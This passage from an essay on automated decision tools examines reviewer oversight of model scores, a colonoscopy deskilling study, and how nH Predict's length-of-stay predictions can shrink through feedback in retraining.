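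But a rating doesn't include the reason for it. A reviewer might give a case 10 out of 10 because the claimant is in intensive care, when most of her tens reflect a strong hunch. The formula treats every ten like her average one, so it will give this one too little weight, as it would with the professor's broken leg. An agency could let her flag decisive facts separately, but reviewers who want to get their way may then flag too many. They may also exaggerate their ratings once they work out how little weight the formula gives them.

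As well as moving information, this arrangement moves authority over the decision from the reviewer to whoever approved the formula. A claimant who wants to question the person responsible has to look for that person instead of the reviewer.

### Keeping data from the model

An agency might also follow Grimon and Mills's untested suggestion to withhold some data from the model, so that the reviewer always has something to contribute. She will sometimes miss a fact that the model would have used, but she may pay closer attention to everything else.

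In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the right decision depends in 50 on a fact that the agency could give the model, and in another 20 on something that no file contains. If the model has the fact, it gets all 50 right, but the human reviewer has so little to do that she grows inattentive and catches only two of the other 20, leaving 18 errors. If the agency withholds the fact, she has to study every case. If she then catches 40 of the 50 and 15 of the 20, 15 errors remain, so withholding the fact prevents three. If she catches only 35 of the 50, 20 errors remain, and withholding the fact harms two more people.

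Withholding data therefore helps only if the gain in the reviewer's alertness to unrecorded facts outweighs what she misses. The agency would also have to tell anyone it harmed that it had the decisive fact on file and kept it from the model on purpose. That is hard to defend if a less harmful method would keep the reviewer attentive. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. An agency could similarly mix in old cases where it knows the score was wrong, or hide the score in a random sample of new ones.

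### Skill without practice

An arrangement may work at first because its reviewers learned to judge cases before the system arrived, but it may not keep working. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

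The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is worrying, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the periods. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations (including those with AI) after the system arrived, and tired or hurried doctors find less. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. Either their own searching had declined so much that the system couldn't make up for it, or something else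 had changed in the same months.

Three months also seems a short time for a doctor to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, a habit that might disappear quickly once they noticed it. Either way, the result is the same for a patient examined in the meantime. A hospital could protect against both the loss of skill and the habit by scheduling regular work without the system and tracking how much each doctor finds. A newly qualified doctor who has always had the highlight is a harder case, because she has no earlier skill to maintain. The Polish study included no such doctors.

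People can also stop asking questions they still know how to ask. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that naviHealth refused most of the requests for longer stays that they dared to make. A case manager who expects a refusal has little reason to find out whether a patient can manage the stairs at home. She makes fewer requests, so on paper she appears to agree with the algorithm, and after a few years the files contain no evidence that stairs mattered.

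### Predictions that shorten the next prediction

A system can also erase evidence of its errors by influencing the data used to train its next version. nH Predict learns from how long earlier patients stayed. Obermeyer, who had exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for need, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also reflects whether patients have family to help them, can get around at home, and can pay when their insurance stops.

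Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 14 days and the other half need 24. The model predicts the average, 19 days, and payment stops then. Patients who need 14 days leave on time, and the others leave after 19. If the company trains the next version on these stays, that version will predict 16.5 days, and repeating the process will shorten the prediction further.

| Version | Predicted stay | Stay of patients who need 14 days | Stay of patients who need 24 days | Average difference from prediction |
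|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 14 | 19 | 2.5 |
| Second | 16.5 | 14 | 16.5 | 1.25 |
| Third | 15.25 | 14 | 15.25 | 0.63 |

The predictions approach 14 days, while half the patients still need 24. The model gets more accurate with each version by the usual measure, because patients leave when it predicts they will. A target of 1% would speed this up.

It is not known whether this has happened with nH Predict. naviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members but would not describe it further, and the company has published no study of the tool's accuracy. If the database includes extra weeks won on appeal or paid for by families, those weeks would slow the process.

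When a language model drafts decisions and developers later train its successor on them, the successor can also lose some of what human-written decisions contained. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rare cases first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevents this. An agency that wants to keep such data has to record which past decisions people made without the system, and have people continue to make some that way.

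For nursing-home stays, the insurer would also need to record why each stay ended. A stay that ended because the patient had recovered shows how long he needed, while one that ended because payment stopped shows only that he needed at least that long. Statisticians have standard methods for estimating an average from such incomplete durations, but the methods work only if somebody who knew the patient's condition on the last day wrote down that he was not ready to leave.
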